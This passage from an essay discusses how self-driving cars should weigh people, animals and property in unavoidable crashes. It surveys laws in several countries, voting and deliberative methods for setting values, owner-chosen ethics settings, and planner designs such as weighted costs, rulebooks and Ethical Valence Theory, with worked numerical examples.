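The rule against weighting people by personal characteristics now applies throughout the European Union under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in wording close to the German Act's. Comeniusblog, a law faculty's blog, describes the protection of human life as a key component of the regulation. The regulation also forbids putting the lives of people inside the car above those of people outside. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing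 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). In May 2026, manufacturers could still use EU approval only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself doesn't rank potential victims. Careful drivers presumably brake for dogs when they safely can, but they would disagree about how much damage to accept to avoid hitting one.

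In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on intelligent vehicles covers permits, insurance and responsibility for crashes. The science ministry's 2025 ethical guidelines for research on automated driving put people's safety first in general terms, but they are not law. Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. The prefecture's public safety commission grants the permit after hearing the local mayor's opinion. The Japanese transport ministry's 2018 safety goal is that automated vehicles should cause no foreseeable and preventable accidents that injure or kill people. It does not cover accidents that hurt only animals or damage only property. California requires companies to certify that their cars can obey traffic law, but has no rule about whom or what the cars should spare.

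| Text | People against animals and property | One person against another | Animals against property |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | People first | No use of personal features | Higher animals first, in the commentary only |
| German Road Traffic Act | Human life first | No weighting by personal characteristics | No ranking |
| EU regulation 2022/1426 | Human life first | No weighting by personal characteristics | No ranking |
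| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| Shenzhen's 2022 regulation | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| Japan's Road Traffic Act | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| California's driverless-car rules | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

None of the binding rules in the table settles the choice between the dog and the parked car. Where the law has no rule, the company decides, as Waymo did with its policy on chipmunks and birds. The European rules also apply a German idea of human dignity in countries that might have chosen differently. That may be good if the idea is right, but nobody asked the public in France or Poland whether a car should ignore age.

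### Children and the ban on using age

Rule 9's ban on distinguishing by age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a seven-year-old or an eighty-year-old man. Most respondents would presumably spare the child, but the rule forbids the car from taking their ages into account.

The conflict comes partly from how the question was asked. When Bigman and Gray gave participants the option of equal treatment, most chose it for age too. A government defending the ban could cite that result, with some caution about the wording.

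German law also treats age differently depending on whether a crash can still be avoided. The traffic code requires drivers to take special care around children and old people, mainly by slowing down and being ready to brake. A driverless car has to follow that rule, so it must try to recognise children. If a crash then becomes unavoidable, the car must ignore age.

This is reasonable because slowing down near a playground protects children by delaying the car a few seconds, while choosing the old man as the victim protects a child by killing him. But a planner compares probabilities continuously and never receives a signal that an accident has become unavoidable. Suppose moving half a metre to the left removes a 2% risk to a child and puts a 1% risk on an old man. The lower total risk can justify this move without considering age. If the two risks were equal, moving over for the child's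 sake would closely resemble the distinction that rule 9 forbids, even though both people would most likely be unharmed.

### Learning how people would vote

If experts can't agree on whether age or numbers should count, a government could ask the public. It can't hold a referendum on every possible crash, but a computer can predict how people would vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

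The system first learns a separate model of each voter. It describes an outcome as a list of features *x*, such as how many adults, children and dogs survive, and gives voter *i* a list of weights *β<sub>i</sub>*, one for each feature. The voter's score for the outcome is

$$U_i(x)=\beta_i\cdot x+\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is random noise that allows for inconsistent answers. The system looks for the weights that best explain the voter's clicks. It then averages the weights of all the voters. In a new dilemma, the car calculates the average score of each outcome and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for a population that fits the averaged model, a broad family of voting methods would pick the same outcome. The car therefore doesn't have to simulate more than a million votes while it is skidding.

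Averaging voters' weights can lead a car to hit a person to save dogs. In an invented example, Anna gives each person saved 5 points and each dog 1 point, while Ben gives each person 3 points and each dog 2 points. The averages are 4 for a person and 1.5 for a dog. If the car must hit either one person or three dogs, saving the person scores 4 and saving the dogs scores 4.5, so the car hits the person, which Rule 7 would forbid. If weights are simply added up, enough dogs will always outweigh a person unless dogs have a weight of zero or someone imposes a separate limit.

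The method is attractive because it gives an answer in any situation that fits the list of features and doesn't require anyone to decide which moral theory is true. It also lets people influence machines that may hit them. But the designers still have to choose the features. With social status on the list, for example, the system can learn to favour executives, but designers who remove it overrule the voters.

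Anyone who sets the values by vote also has to choose the electorate, which can't include animals under any voting system. If every Moral Machine respondent had one vote, the countries with the largest samples would count thousands of times as much as those with the smallest. Giving each country one vote would fix that but would give a citizen of Luxembourg far more influence than a citizen of India.

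### A majority that goes in circles

Voting can also fail when everyone votes honestly and the electorate is right. Suppose three regions have the same number of voters, and everyone within a region agrees on what a car should spare when it can't spare everything.

| Region | Spare first | Spare second | Spare last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet | Livestock | Parked car |
| 2 | Livestock | Parked car | Pet |
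| 3 | Parked car | Pet | Livestock |

Regions 1 and 3 would spare the pet over livestock, Regions 1 and 2 would spare livestock over the parked car, and Regions 2 and 3 would spare the parked car over the pet. Each of these choices has the support of two-thirds of voters. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each region's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

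A planner that follows majorities would then spare different things depending on the order in which it compares the options. If it compares the pet with livestock first, the pet wins but then loses to the parked car, so the planner spares the car. If it compares livestock with the parked car first, livestock wins but then loses to the pet, so the planner spares the pet.

Counting points doesn't help here, because if each region gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options get three points. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how voters rank those two, and avoid giving one voter all the power.

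Averaging scores avoids the circle by counting how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. Suppose people in region 1 love their pets and give them 10 points, livestock 5 and parked cars 0. Region 2 gives livestock 3, parked cars 2 and pets 0, and region 3 gives parked cars 2, pets 1 and livestock 0. Pets get 11 points in total, livestock 8 and parked cars 4, so the self-driving car spares the pet because region 1 gave larger scores than the other regions.

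Whether that is fair depends on what the numbers measure. Nobody on the Moral Machine website stated how strongly they felt. In a model like the one Noothigattu and colleagues used, people who answer very consistently tend to get larger weights, and so more influence, than people who hesitate, even if they hesitate because they are thinking carefully.

Voting is unlikely to produce a circular ranking where people largely agree, so a vote would probably still put human beings above pets. Circular rankings are more likely among pets, livestock and property, where opinion seems to vary more and most laws don't address how to rank them.

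Asking voters to choose a point on a scale can avoid the problem. Suppose five equal regions vote on how much damage to a parked car is worth accepting to save a dog, and their preferred figures are $0, $300, $800, $2,000 and $10,000. If each region always prefers a figure closer to its own, $800 beats any alternative, because at least three regions prefer it to any lower figure and at least three prefer it to any higher one. The region that prefers $10,000 can't raise the result by asking for $1 million instead. This kind of vote suits only questions that have a range of defensible answers.

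### Filtering opinion through ethical theory

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a way to use public opinion without always following it. They think some preferences should never count, however popular. For example, many people would probably want a car to save members of their own ethnic group first. They also reject leaving everything to philosophers, who disagree with each other and rely on their own intuitions.

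Their method adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. The collective version uses the public's judgements instead of one person's and is meant to produce a policy rather than a complete moral theory.

The method starts by collecting public preferences and "laundering" them, which means removing answers that depend on how a question is worded, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample. Where possible, researchers also compare what people say with what they do. This comparison needs care because habits such as driving past people at crossings can be a poor guide to what drivers value.

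Next, the deliberators check the remaining preferences against the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. A preference gains support if several theories justify it for different reasons. The deliberators drop it if it conflicts with most reasonable theories. Citizens' juries can discuss the values at stake first, and then a smaller group of policymakers and specialists drafts a policy and submits it to the normal democratic process.

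Savulescu and colleagues try this out on some of the Moral Machine's preferences:

| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Rawls's contractualism | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports | Supports | Rejects trading some people's rights for others' good |
| Save the young | Supports | Probably supports | Rejects |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The contractualist asks what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian, the child or the pensioner. They would want the larger group to survive, because each of them would probably be in it. They might also favour the young, who have lived less and have more to look forward to, though Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that people's choices from this position are more complicated.

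Gender is therefore easier to exclude than age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no general way to handle a preference that some theories support and others reject. A policy based on such a preference could be democratically legitimate but only partly justified. Their method therefore can't resolve the conflict between rule 9 and public opinion.

They also trust the data too much. They think the huge sample and the similar answers from different groups make up for the surplus of young men, but neither corrects for who chose to take part. They infer that wording had little influence, since people who read the descriptions answered like those who saw only pictures. But neither group had the option to treat people equally. A proper laundering stage would have caught this before the philosophers' stage.

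The choice of theories matters even more for a car that has to work in many countries. All three in the table come from European and American philosophy. A panel in Kyoto or Jakarta might include a Buddhist, Confucian or Islamic account, and a preference that looked well supported in Oxford could have less support there. The three theories also disagree about whether animals count. Utilitarians count them, Kant did not, and the imaginary negotiators in Rawls's theory are all human.

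Even so, this is the only one of the four approaches in which people are asked to explain their preferences before anyone acts on them. If a jury in an Indian city explained that it wanted more protection for parked rickshaws because the owners had no insurance, policymakers could address the lack of insurance.

### Letting owners choose

The simplest way to avoid imposing one ranking on everyone is to let each owner choose their own, an option known as a personal ethical setting. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a dial that runs from protecting other people, through impartiality, to protecting the passengers. In a cost function, turning the dial changes how much harm to the passengers counts relative to harm to everyone else. The two count equally at the midpoint, and harm to people outside the car hardly counts at the selfish end.

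The best practical argument for the dial is what Takaguchi and colleagues call the utility paradox. A rule that saves the most people in each crash could lead to more deaths overall if it puts people off buying automated cars. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier American survey by the Moral Machine researchers, in which participants rated their willingness to buy on a scale that ran to 100. They gave a car that would protect them and their families 50, and one that would sacrifice them 19. Takaguchi and colleagues found that people in Britain and Japan were less willing to buy a car if the government fixed its setting than if they could choose it themselves.

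Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and that replacing them all with automated cars would cut deaths by 90%. If a compulsory ethics setting leads half of drivers to switch, the total falls to 550, with 500 deaths caused by the remaining human drivers and 50 by automated cars. If letting owners choose the setting leads 60% to switch, the total falls to 460, with 400 deaths caused by human drivers and 60 by automated cars. Even if selfish settings then raised the deaths caused by automated cars by a third, from 60 to 80, the total would be 480, still below 550.

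The argument depends on how many buyers the compulsory setting would put off. The surveys asked about imaginary purchases and reminded people that their own car might kill them. Passengers now ride in robotaxis every day without knowing how the software ranks them against pedestrians, so the effect may be much smaller in practice.

The German commission also raised a concern about freedom. It describes a driver on a mountain road who comes upon children playing and can save them only by driving over a cliff. The driver could choose to give up his life, but if a programmer made the decision years earlier, somebody else has given it up for him. The commission saw this as a threat to personal autonomy, even if the programmer's decision was morally correct.

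But most of the people whom a setting puts at risk don't own the car. A pedestrian can't choose, or even see, whether an approaching car is set to "protect passengers". Savulescu and colleagues expect many owners to protect their own families or people like themselves if they can. Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, add that each owner is safer with a selfish setting whatever the others choose, but if everyone picks one, more people die and everyone is worse off. However, Savulescu and his colleagues on the later British and Japanese survey concluded that some choice of settings may be best after all.

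People already buy heavy cars that protect them while putting others at greater risk, and defenders of choice can cite this as a precedent. But it is a reason to regulate heavy cars more strictly, and it doesn't justify adding a control meant to move danger from the buyer to a stranger.

A fairer dial would let owners accept more risk themselves to protect people outside the car, but not give those people less than equal protection. This would respect the driver on the mountain road, and it seems compatible with the German and European rules, which don't forbid giving people outside priority over those inside, only the reverse. It would still need a limit for passengers, because a child in the back seat hasn't agreed to go over the cliff.

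Many automated cars won't have a private owner. In its 2021 bill, the German government assumed that ordinary citizens would not own driverless vehicles for the foreseeable future. Robotaxis belong to companies, so leaving the choice to the owner returns the decision to the business that wrote or bought the software. The company could let passengers choose the ethics setting at the start of each ride, but a cyclist in the next lane would still have no say.

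## Writing the values into the software, with a worked example

Whoever sets the values, engineers have to turn them into something a planner can calculate many times a second. They can put a number on every kind of harm and add the numbers up, rank a set of rules, or rank the road users themselves. The choice has ethical consequences, because the same opinions about dogs, cyclists and parked cars can lead to different driving under each design.

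### The street scene in numbers

In the opening scene, a dog runs out in front of a car, which can brake in its lane, swerve towards a cyclist or swerve into a parked car. Suppose the software assigns 50 units of harm to a minor injury to a person, 1,000 to a serious injury, 5 to damage to the parked car and *w* to the dog's death. These figures are imaginary, but if a serious injury is valued at the average for high-income countries, its 200 to 1 ratio to the car damage implies a repair bill of about $4,150.

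| Path | Chance of killing the dog | Harm to people | Damage to property | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.6 | 0.02 chance of a minor injury | None | 0.6*w* + 1 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.01 chance of a serious injury | None | 0.05*w* + 10 |
| Hit the parked car | 0.05 | 0.03 chance of a minor injury | Certain | 0.05*w* + 6.5 |

Braking costs 0.6 times *w* for the dog, plus 0.02 times 50, or 1, for the passenger. Hitting the parked car costs 0.05 times *w* for the dog, 5 for the damage and 1.5 for the passenger. The planner takes the path with the lowest total, so it changes its choice where these two are equal:

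$$0.6w+1=0.05w+6.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=10$$

Below 10 the car brakes, and above 10 it hits the parked car. It never swerves towards the cyclist, because that always costs 3.5 units more than hitting the parked car. But if there is no parked car on the street, the choice is between braking and the cyclist:

$$0.6w+1=0.05w+10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w\approx 16.4$$

Suppose a country sets *w* at 20 because most people there want a car to hit a parked car rather than a dog. On an otherwise empty street, its cars will then risk seriously injuring a cyclist to save a dog. Nobody asked the public about that case, and many people who would dent a parked car to save a dog would be appalled by it.

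The penalty for property damage can have the same effect. If the penalty for damaging the parked car is above 8.5 units, swerving towards the cyclist has a lower total penalty than hitting the parked car. With *w* at 20 and damage at 9, the totals are 13 for braking, 11.5 for hitting the parked car and 11 for endangering the cyclist. Engineers who raised the damage penalty out of sympathy for uninsured rickshaw drivers could therefore shift the danger to cyclists.

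Different values can also lead to the same driving. A car brakes if the dog counts for 8 and the damage for 5, and it also brakes if the dog counts for 12 and the damage for 8. Someone watching it brake could not tell how much the people who chose the numbers cared about dogs or parked cars. Companies may be reluctant to publish the numbers, because anyone could then work out exactly how they weigh one harm against another. At *w* = 20, for example, fifty dead dogs count as much as one serious injury.

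### A planner that shares out risk

The simple formula adds up harm without regard to who bears it. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues also considers how the risk is spread, using a risk cost with four parts:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B J_B+w_E J_E+w_M J_M-w_B J_R$$

*J<sub>B</sub>* is the average risk to everyone the car has detected. *J<sub>E</sub>* is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it penalises paths that concentrate the risk on one of them. *J<sub>M</sub>* depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and comes from John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. *J<sub>R</sub>* gives a person's risk less weight in the average if that person is responsible for it. The planner's fifth principle is a ceiling on acceptable risk. If no path stays under it, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk until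 an acceptable path becomes available.

Responsibility can come from breaking traffic rules, from driving a heavy vehicle, or from having had more room to avoid the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash. The discount can never reach 100%, because the car would then give no weight to harming the responsible person. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

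The equality term can lead the planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one path gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, while another raises the pedestrian's risk to 0.05 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The average risk rises from 0.03 to 0.05, but the difference falls from 0.04 to zero. With equal weights, the first path scores 0.07 and the second 0.05, so the planner chooses the second, lower-scoring path if the two are otherwise alike and both stay under the ceiling. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. To prevent it here, equality would need less than half the weight of average risk.

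Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights when they tested the risk-sharing planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own vehicle and a standard one that ignored risk. In the hundred most dangerous moments for each group of road users, both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the risk-sharing planner exposed pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people to much less risk, and its own vehicle to only slightly more.

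The simulated crashes supported this less clearly, because there were few of them and the total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same with the selfish planner as with the risk-sharing one. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the team had to leave out the responsibility principle. The study is decent evidence that a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people, but it did not test how responsibility, the most culturally disputed of the principles, works in traffic.

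The team did not recommend particular weights, which they think should come from social consensus. A country that is strict about jaywalking could increase the discount for breaking rules, and one that puts pedestrians first could increase the discount for heavy vehicles. These settings would reflect a country's views on fairness between people but not its views on dogs, because the planner counts only human injury.

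*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when minimising risk. This makes it easier to see who gains from a given setting, but somebody still has to decide whose perspective the car should take.

### Rulebooks and the order of outcomes

nuTonomy's priority order, in which avoiding a collision outranks staying behind a double line, is an example of a design that Censi and colleagues call a rulebook. A rulebook is a finite set of rules, each with a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, and a ranking that may have gaps. An outcome includes what everyone on the road does, as well as what the car does. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave them unranked.

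The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranking rule that *x* violates less:

$$x\lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y)\text{, there is an } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

That is why crossing the line is better than colliding. But the rulebook doesn't rank two outcomes when each does better on a different rule, neither rule outranks the other, and no higher rule separates the outcomes.

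Engineers also have to decide how to measure a violation. Censi and colleagues point out that a speed-limit rule that scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise is not much use, because once a car has had to exceed the limit for a good reason, slowing down again would not lower its score. They suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

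A rule about animals would need a measure too. If it counted deaths, a cow and a cat would matter equally. If it gave each species its own score, it would rank species within what looked like a single rule, and people who debated only the order of the rules could miss that ranking.

In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, so that it couldn't avoid both. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions by fault, the car stayed in its lane and had a faster collision with a vehicle that was coming the wrong way. Whether avoiding fault justifies a faster collision is a moral question, and it would be easy to overlook in a list that only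 ranks one kind of collision above another.

### When a tiny risk decides everything

In the street scene, suppose that harm to people outranks everything else. Expected human harm is 1 for braking, 1.5 for hitting the parked car and 10 for swerving towards the cyclist. The car brakes, and it would still brake if *w* were a million, because the planner considers harm to animals only when options tie on human harm. Braking has a 60% chance of killing the dog, compared with 5% for hitting the parked car, but it avoids adding one percentage point to the passenger's risk of a minor injury.

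Under a strict order that puts human safety first, a car always takes the path with the lower estimated risk to people, however small the difference. Two paths almost never carry exactly the same estimated risk, so the rules below human safety would rarely affect the choice. If one country ranked animals above property and another ranked property above animals, their cars would still drive almost identically.

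Engineers can imitate a strict order by multiplying human harm by a large number. With a factor of 100, the weighted total is 0.6*w* + 100 for braking and 0.05*w* + 155 for hitting the parked car, so the car changes its choice at *w* = 100 instead of 10. A larger factor raises the switching point but doesn't remove it. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that a finite weighted sum generally allows trades between levels. It matches a strict order only in the limit, as the weight of each lower rule approaches zero relative to the weight of the rule above it.

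The method starts with moderate weights and gradually reduces those of the lower rules while the planner searches for a path. This helps because a planner that considers only the top rule at first can get stuck on a poor path that it would have avoided by considering all the rules together. Engineers may therefore use weights to carry out a priority order, so finding weights in the code doesn't prove that the designers meant to trade lives against repair costs.

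A more sensible priority order would ignore trivial differences in human risk. Suppose differences of less than 1 unit count as ties. Braking and hitting the parked car then tie, and the planner rules out the cyclist's path. If property comes next, the car brakes, because braking damages no property. If animals come next, it hits the parked car, because that cuts the dog's chance of dying from 60% to 5%.

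This lets people disagree about dogs and parked cars without endangering the cyclist or having to give a dog a numerical value. If there is no parked car, the self-driving car brakes under either ranking, however highly the public values dogs.

But the planner still needs a figure for how much human risk to ignore. Over 10,000 encounters like this one, putting animals above property would save about 5,500 dogs, but it would damage 10,000 parked cars and cause about 100 extra minor injuries. Whoever set the margin at 1 unit would have judged those injuries acceptable.

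Treating small differences as ties can also make the ranking inconsistent. Take three paths:

| Path | Expected harm to people | Chance of killing the dog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 60% |
| B | 1.8 | 30% |
| C | 2.6 | 5% |

If animals come directly after people, B beats A, because the difference in human harm is only 0.8 and B is better for the dog. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the difference in human harm between them is 1.6. The preferences form a circle, as they did when the three regions voted on pets, livestock and parked cars, but here they come from a single ranking.

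A fixed threshold avoids the circle. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives every rule its own acceptable level of risk, *γ*, and counts only the excess:

$$r_{\text{risk}}=\max(\rho-\gamma,\,0)$$

Here *ρ* is the risk of violating the rule on a given path. Wongpiromsarn proves that this version can't produce circular preferences. With a threshold of 2 units for harm to people, paths A and B both score zero, C scores 0.6, and the planner chooses B. In the street scene, braking and hitting the parked car both score zero and the cyclist's path scores 8, so the car drives as it did when small differences counted as ties.

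The drawback is that the rule gives no weight to risks below the threshold. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies the design to a car merging onto a motorway. Avoiding collisions comes first, then not forcing the vehicle behind to brake, then keeping a three-second gap, then comfort. Once the collision risk is acceptable, reducing it further brings no benefit under the rule. A car that could keep human harm at 0.1 units might therefore let it rise to 1.9 for a smoother ride. Engineers could reduce this problem by adding human harm to the ranking a second time, below animals but above comfort and delay.

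### A shared base with local additions

Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two rules that a rulebook can leave unranked. Suppose an international rulebook leaves these two unranked, puts harm to people above both and sets a threshold of 2 units for that harm. In the street scene, the cyclist's path then ranks last, but neither braking nor hitting the parked car ranks above the other, because braking is worse for the dog and hitting the car is worse for property. Each country can then decide how to rank the two rules.

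Censi and colleagues allow three operations for filling in a rulebook. Priority refinement adds a ranking between rules that had none. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by giving each a positive weight and adding them up. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones. They proved that none of these operations reverses the original rulebook's strict preferences between outcomes.

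One country could use priority refinement to put animals above property, and its cars would hit the parked car. Another could put property above animals, and its cars would brake. A third could give the two rules equal rank and merge them with weights. Its cars would then compare 0.6*w* with 0.05*w* + 5 and change their choice at about *w* = 9.1. The dog again has a numerical weight, but that weight can't make the car endanger the cyclist, because the car applies the rule about people first. This is the best compromise between weights and priorities in the example, because weights are least objectionable between harms that people already accept trading, such as a dead dog and a damaged door.

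Whether the shared base includes animals from the start matters a great deal. Suppose it contains only people and property. Braking then counts as strictly better than hitting the parked car, because nobody faces an unacceptable risk and braking damages no property. If a country later inserts a rule about animals above property, the order reverses. Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "a very destructive operation" in general, because it can overturn choices that the rulebook had already settled. Adding a rule about animals at the bottom is safe, but then the dog counts only when property damage is equal. If the base leaves out animals, other countries would therefore have to either accept a low place for them or rewrite the rules they were supposed to share.

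nuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". They proposed an international rulebook for whatever holds everywhere, with regional rules for matters such as the side of the road. Apart from human safety at the top, they considered every priority between groups "open for discussion". They also thought that public regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

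Their own examples suggest that even the top priority needs discussion. People can agree that human safety comes first and still disagree about which person the car should protect, whether fault should count, how much risk is trivial, and whether a passenger's bruise matters as much as another person's broken leg.

Some local differences could enter the software without anyone debating them. Censi and colleagues suggest using recorded driving to learn details such as how far a car stays from obstacles, so that it adapts to the local driving culture. They say the top-ranked safety rules would prevent this from ever compromising safety. That is plausible for the gap beside a parked car, but the gap beside a cyclist is partly a safety matter. If the collision risk is already below its threshold, the rules could still allow a learned habit of passing cyclists too closely.

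### The same ranking with different attitudes to risk

Two countries could adopt identical rulebooks and still want different driving, because they may weigh risk differently. For each rule, the planner has to turn many possible outcomes into one figure. It can use the average, the worst case, the average of the worst few outcomes, or a level that the outcome will exceed only rarely, such as once in a thousand times.

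Wongpiromsarn uses an invented case to show how much this matters. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them will step into the road. If it slows down at all, someone may think it is giving way, and the chance rises to 1%. The measure of violation is the square of the car's speed on impact, which is 225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 if it brakes gently.

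| Way of measuring the risk | Keep the same speed | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

The average outcome of gentle braking is almost eight times as bad as that of not slowing down, but its worst case is better. A regulator that tolerated a 0.1% chance of a collision would let the car keep going. A stricter regulator would require it either to brake hard enough to stop or to move a metre sideways, depending on how far it is allowed to leave its lane.

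None of these choices changes the order of the rules, which always puts pedestrians first. The probabilities also depend on local habits, so two cars with the same rulebook and measure could behave differently in Strasbourg and Nagoya, where pedestrians cross against the light at very different rates. Someone who saw this might wrongly conclude that the cars' designers valued pedestrians differently.

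### Ethical Valence Theory

Unlike a rulebook, which ranks rules, Ethical Valence Theory ranks the people on the road. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes it as a compromise between moral theory and public opinion. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger if a collision would injure them more severely. Each also has a valence, a weight added to the claim according to what society finds acceptable. A decision rule called a moral profile then combines the claims and valences.

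The theory measures harm by how much a collision changes a person's speed, multiplied by a factor for how vulnerable that person is. For road user *k* and action *a*, the expected harm is

$$h_{k}(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\;c_k\,\lVert v_f-v_i\rVert$$

where *p* is the probability of each result *s′*, *c<sub>k</sub>* is the vulnerability factor, and *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the velocities before and after the impact.

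Evans and colleagues give an example of a valence ranking, based on research into Western preferences. It puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. Under their first moral profile, risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under their second, threshold egoism, the car protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

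They then worked through a case in which a car can't avoid hitting a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall:

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, all three collisions exceed the limits for severe injury, so the altruistic profile falls back on protecting the passengers and the egoistic one on protecting the people outside. At 27 km/h, hitting the wall changes the car's speed by 6.07 metres per second, which is below the limit of 7.78 for a frontal crash, so the altruistic car can spare the pedestrian. The collision with the pedestrian is also below the relevant limit, so the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

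A buyer who chose "altruism" would probably be horrified to learn that the car would run over a child at 54 km/h to protect its passengers. The severity limits matter as much as the ranking but are much harder for the public to notice. If the public debates only the valences, it leaves half the decision to whoever sets the limits.

Harm to the wall counts as zero in this calculation. Evans and colleagues deliberately disregard any historical, cultural or emotional value an object may have, so a roadside shrine would count for no more than a concrete block. Animals have no claims either. In the street scene, braking and hitting the parked car both leave the cyclist unharmed. Under the altruistic profile, the car breaks such ties by protecting its passengers, so it brakes, as it does under the strict human-first order.

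The theory makes disagreement over how to rank people unusually easy to see, because anyone can read the ranking and object that an old passenger should come before a young one. Evans and colleagues accept that some cultures honour the old more than others do, and think local research could set the valences to match. But they acknowledge that the German ethics commission's ban on using age might leave only categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". That would remove much of the cultural variation the theory was meant to accommodate.

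Even a category as seemingly harmless as helmet use can cause problems. Evans and colleagues discuss Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm but gives riders a reason to stop wearing them, while hitting the other rider looks like a punishment for breaking the rules. The helmet affects both the likely injury and what the public finds acceptable, so researchers running a survey would have to find out which of the two their respondents had in mind.

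*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, extends valences to ordinary driving. If a person outside the car has a stronger claim than the passengers, the penalty for getting close to that person increases, and the car slows down or leaves more room. This is an improvement because valences now affect everyday risks as well as rare crashes.

The chapter also offers three ways to choose when every option ends in a collision. A utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm, with each person's harm multiplied by a valence:

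$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_i w_i\,h_i(a)$$

If the dog had a valence, this would amount to the weighted cost function and have the same problem on a street without parked cars. An egalitarian rule adds a penalty for spreading harm unevenly. A contractarian rule, inspired by Rawls, is designed to reduce the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also requires the car to obey traffic law and not to endanger uninvolved people, such as those on the pavement. The car therefore couldn't cross a solid line even to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

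Evans and colleagues say a valence should reflect considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, and is not a measure of someone's popularity. But they also want valences to reflect a population's common sense, which a survey can't easily separate from prejudice. If most people in a country favoured executives over homeless people, engineers could give executives a higher valence without violating the theory. Evans and colleagues expect laws and ethical principles to set the limits, and recommend reviewing the valences as opinion changes.

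### When the car is wrong about what it sees

All these designs depend on accurate information about what is in front of the car. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists several conditions for this kind of crash, including that the perception system had given the pole "a low damage score" and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo updated the software and maps of all 672 affected vehicles.

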